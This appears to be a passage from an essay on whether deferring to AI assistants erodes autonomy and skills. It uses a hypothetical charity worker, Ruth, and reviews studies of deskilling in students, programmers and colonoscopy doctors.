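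Dividing the work may avoid some of these problems. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this too is only a correlation. The assistant could check the sums and the insurance while Ruth rang former clients to ask how the builder had treated their tenants. She would then be judging something she knew about, instead of looking for mistakes in a comparison that reads smoothly even when it is wrong.

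### Choosing to defer

Ruth could reply that following a better judge is also a decision, and often a good one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best thing to do. If Ruth can't tell which of the assistant's 100 verdicts are wrong, she gets 80 right by always following it and 75 by following it half the time. Insisting on her own view would cost the charity money and might not make her more autonomous, since passengers can leave the flying to a pilot without losing their autonomy.

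On this view, Ruth decides who should judge the quotes and leaves the individual verdicts to the assistant. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes handing over a narrow task, as one does with a calculator, from giving up control of the reasoning that the task is part of. Ruth keeps that control if she has decided what she wants from a builder and uses the ranking as one step towards getting it, but gives it up if the assistant also decides what a good builder is.

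Her deference is also her own only if she has some reason to think the assistant is the better judge. She could look for one by comparing last year's rankings with the final bills, or by asking someone who doesn't use the assistant to compare them. It isn't enough that the assistant sounds convincing, since many of Jones and colleagues' participants found an AI convincing even though it was always wrong. She would also need to know whether the developer takes a commission from builders, because the assistant may become less accurate if its developer has an interest in which builder she chooses.

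Ruth must be able to stop deferring, and to notice when she should. She can do this without checking everything. Suppose the assistant begins to leave insurance out of one comparison in five. If she examines ten comparisons chosen at random, the chance that at least one omits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Occasional checks also ease the conflict between trusting a tool automatically and using it carefully. But they work only if she still knows enough to spot a missing item, which she may not after years of leaving comparisons to the assistant. And being able to refuse its proposals doesn't protect her if she approves them all without looking.

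How she came to defer also matters. If she looked at the assistant's record and decided her time was better spent with tenants, the arrangement could count as hers on all three accounts of autonomy. If she drifted into it because checking made her feel slow and stupid, Frankfurt might still count her as autonomous if she was content, but the other two accounts would give reason to doubt that she was.

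These conditions are easiest to meet when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on Ruth's values. Whether a roof leaks is one such question, and over time she can find out how often the assistant is right about roofs. It may also be more accurate than she is about what a degree costs and how many evenings she has free. But no record of accuracy could show that it is a better judge of whether studying is worth those evenings. It might be able to predict how satisfied she would be in five years if she enrolled and if she didn't. That would be useful evidence, but she would still have to decide how much her later satisfaction should count against the value of having tried.

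Ruth could have good reason each time she follows the assistant on builders, letters, bookings and the order of her tasks, and still end up deciding hardly anything herself. No formula shows how much deference is too much, but she can choose in advance which decisions to keep. She might let the assistant pick the builders from now on, but stop asking it what to do with her evenings.

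## What the person can do when the AI is taken away

If Ruth lets her assistant choose builders, she gets less practice at judging quotes, and in a few years she may be worse at it than she was before she had the assistant. She might not find out until she has to choose without it, such as during an outage. Someone who values self-reliance would say she had lost some control over her life. A defender of the extended mind would ask why anyone should measure her ability without a tool she uses every day.

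### Three scores

Suppose Ruth takes a test of how well she judges builders' quotes. She scores 60 out of 100 before she starts using the assistant, 85 with its help, and 52 without it two years later. If researchers tested her only with the assistant, they would record 85 whether her unaided score had fallen to 52, stayed at 60 or risen to 70. If it had risen to 70, she would have learnt something from the assistant that she keeps without it. If it had stayed at 60, she would lose exactly what the assistant added. At 52, she loses more than it added, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect when skills atrophy.

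The drop from 60 to 52 is a better measure of harm than the drop from 85 to 52, because losing any useful tool leaves its user worse off.

Even comparing a learner's scores before and after using an AI can mislead. A beginner who goes from 20 to 40 while using an AI has improved, but if practising alone would have taken her to 55, she is 15 points behind where she would have been. Experiments on learning therefore need a group that never had the AI. Such experiments can show that people learnt less than they would have without it, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

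### Learning with the answer at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI.

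KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17 per cent lower on a test that everyone took unaided. Students with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. For example, if the students without AI got 40 of 100 practice problems right and scored 50 on the test, the chatbot group would have got about 59 right and scored about 42, and the tutor group would have got about 91 right and scored about 50.

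The tutor's results suggest that a different design can prevent the harm. But its users did far better in practice and no better on the test, so a school that judged either system by the practice problems would have overestimated how much students learned. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning. This is a reason for caution about surveys that rely on self-ratings, such as *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026). Among 421 Chinese undergraduates, those who used AI more rated their own analytical skills higher, but the survey did not test those skills without the AI.

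Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives 17 per cent. They were also not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

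Quiz scores and completion times varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own mistakes, took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

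The experiment covers one short task and a quiz straight afterwards. Its pilot studies show how hard it has become to measure unaided work. On one recruitment platform, 35 per cent of people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after more explicit instructions.

### Giving up sooner

In three online experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*) gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-5 to use while solving problems and had others work alone. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive it. After 5 to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do unaided. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

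| Task | People analysed | Correct: AI removed | Correct: never had AI | Skipped: AI removed | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but kept weak participants who got their answers from the AI. When they used a pretest to exclude people instead, the gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

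In the experiment with the pretest, 61 per cent of the people who had the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for those who said they hadn't used it. The three groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were weaker from the start, though they may have cared less about the task.

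Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take and keep them from finding out what they can do. A simpler explanation is that people were annoyed at losing a tool that did the work. In the later experiments, the people who worked alone also lost a sidebar, but it contained only general tips or solutions they had already seen, so they had little to miss. Annoyance might wear off within the hour, whereas a changed sense of effort might build up over months of use. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because participants took the final problems immediately.

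### Doctors who already had the skill

Experienced professionals offer a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a system and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who averaged 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

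The doctors may have become less watchful. Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they used such a system. But the patients before and after also differed, and Budzyń and colleagues adjusted only for the differences they knew about, so others may remain. They didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a general trend could explain part of the decline.

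In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared the performance of 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, the chance of finding such a polyp was about the same afterwards as before. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent with the AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, with no significant change.

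The Norwegian study had no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a modest decline, but hardly one as large as in Poland, although the two studies counted different things. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in performance in unaided examinations, and found that doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas improved. That study was done at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

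On this evidence, AI may reduce experienced doctors' skill, but nobody has shown that it generally does. Unlike students who ask AI for answers, the doctors kept practising, because they still inspected every bowel themselves while the system marked spots on the screen.

### Skills and basic capacities

A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the most to raise fears about AI's effect on the brain. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, reports that Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 volunteers as they wrote essays. Some used only their own knowledge, some could search Google, and some could use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group showed the lowest connectivity between brain regions and later found it harder to quote from their essays.

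Liu and colleagues point out that the sample was small. With 54 people in three groups, a few unusual volunteers can shift an average. The measurements also describe the brain during a task, and someone who does less of the work will normally show less activity, as a passenger does compared with a driver. Kosmyna accepts that lower activity needn't mean less involvement, so she also points to the trouble ChatGPT users had quoting their essays. But people would naturally remember less of a text that a machine had largely written. When volunteers who had first written unaided revised their essays with ChatGPT, their brain connectivity stayed high.

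*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn and keep skills such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft through practice, so Cash and colleagues expect those who hand all the practice to an AI to learn less and forget more. Basic abilities, such as selective attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it), seem to resist change. People who train on a memory task get better at that task but hardly any better at remembering in general. If deliberate training does so little to improve these abilities, using an AI may not weaken them much either.

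That inference is plausible but uncertain, because something hard to improve can still be easy to damage. Many things can damage healthy eyesight, for example, though few exercises sharpen it. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, could have a similar influence. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) raises more concern, considering whether habitually handing over mental work could deplete "cognitive reserve", the margin that helps a brain keep working despite age or disease. Chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, so nobody has followed their users long enough to find out.

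Even if only skills suffer, people could lose a great deal, because an assistant can summarise, analyse, suggest and decide, while a calculator takes over only one kind of task. Evan Risko, one of the psychologists behind the review, told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

Most of the measured effects are short-term. The programmers and Liu and colleagues' participants took their tests within minutes of using AI. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by André Barcaui, though, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a more lasting disadvantage. Cash and colleagues, however, cite preliminary evidence that people who use AI for feedback, or study its writing as a model, can do better afterwards without it. The effects of missed learning can also last without any decline in the brain. A student who never learnt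 a method won't acquire it just by avoiding chatbots for a month, though she could still learn it.

### Which losses cost autonomy

A person who can do less alone isn't necessarily less autonomous. If Ruth forgot how to do long division, she would lose very little autonomy. Many companies make calculators, none of them gains from giving her a wrong answer, and a rough estimate would usually tell her if she had pressed the wrong key. Long division also has little influence on what she wants to do with her life.

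Losing the ability to judge the assistant would harm Ruth more. Suppose it makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 comparisons of builders. If she catches seven of them, she ends up with 97 sound comparisons. If she loses her skill and catches only two, she ends up with 92, although the assistant is as good as ever. She would also be less likely to notice if it got worse, or if the developer began to favour builders who pay a commission. Shen and Tamkin's results are worrying because the largest gap between their two groups was in debugging, the skill a programmer needs to find the errors in an AI's code.

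A person also needs some memory of her own to notice a change in her records. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When researchers secretly added a word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. If Ruth kept her reasons for wanting the degree only in the assistant's notes, and a faulty summary altered them, she might mistake the altered reasons for her own.

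Ruth's ability to leave matters as well. She can leave if she could stop using the assistant without losing more than she could reasonably accept. The three scores show part of what she would lose. When she began, giving up the assistant would have taken her from 85 to 60, a loss of 25 points. Now it would take her to 52, a loss of 33. The assistant is no better than before, but its developer could raise the price further, or change the terms more in its own favour, before she would leave. If a rival's assistant would get her to 83, she could switch to it, losing 2 points and having to move her notes. Competition wouldn't help her if every assistant had the same fault, or if she wanted to plan her life without one.

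She must also believe that she could manage without the AI. One junior software developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) says that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". That may be an accurate judgement, or it may be the kind of lost self-trust that relational theorists of autonomy worry about. To stop using the AI, she would also have to keep going while she did badly for a time. If the tendency to give up that Liu and colleagues observed lasts, it would threaten autonomy more than a weakness in fractions would, because people need persistence to regain any lost skill.

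Some people can't do without an aid and are no less autonomous for it. Someone who needs insulin every day can still govern her own life, and taking away Helen's glasses to make her more independent would be cruel. People in their position need a reliable supply and a say in how the aid changes. But Ruth could once judge builders without help, and it matters whether she knowingly gave that up. The Turkish students made no such choice, since they thought they were learning more than they were.

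### Testing a mind without its tools

Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, which quotes Andy Clark, gives the extended-mind reply to all this. If a phone's directions are always available and rarely wrong, a traveller arrives whether she relies on the phone or on her hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Testing her without the phone would then be like testing her without part of her brain, and failing would not show that she is bad at finding her way.

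The reply is right that a low score without the tool doesn't show that a person has become less capable in her ordinary life. But it applies only to tools that have become part of someone's mind, and few of the tools in the experiments would qualify. Liu and colleagues' participants had their assistant for about ten minutes, and many of them used it to get answers, which is outsourcing by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definitions. The reply fits Ruth better, because she has used her tool daily for two years.

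Even for her, much depends on the words "always available and rarely wrong". Clark himself told Frankel that people who extend their minds into online services are vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. A hippocampus can fail too, but no company can withdraw it or profit from changing it. Doctors also test parts of a person separately when they have reason to. An optician covers one eye at a time so that the stronger eye doesn't hide a problem in the weaker one, even though both eyes are part of the patient. In the same way, one can accept that the assistant is part of Ruth and still want to know how well the rest of her works without it.

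Taken strictly, the reply would require examiners to let every candidate bring her own AI. Whether they should depends on what the exam is for. If it certifies that an accountant will get a firm's books right, and the firm always has an AI on hand, the firm learns little about her work from a test without one. But if everyone brings a strong assistant, the marks may mostly reflect how good the assistants are and which candidates could pay for the best.

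An examiner could instead give every candidate the same assistant and plant errors in its answers. If it is wrong on 5 of 20 questions, a candidate who copies everything gets 15 right, while one who corrects four of the errors and changes nothing else gets 19. This tests the ability to judge an AI, which an accountant will need at work. Someone who thinks the assistant is part of the candidate's mind can also accept the test, because it measures the candidate and the assistant together.

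Schools also need to test students unaided to find out who is ready for the next step. Liu and colleagues point out that algebra depends on fractions, even though a machine can do both. This doesn't rule out every tool in every subject. A student with dyslexia should be allowed to use software that reads the questions aloud in a history exam, because without it the exam would partly test reading. In a reading test, the same software would do the reading that the school wants to measure.

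Nobody will examine Ruth, but she could test herself twice a year by judging ten old quotes without the assistant and comparing her verdicts with how the jobs turned out. Cash and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of refresher training would maintain a skill. The test would at least show her the 52, so that she could decide whether she minded.
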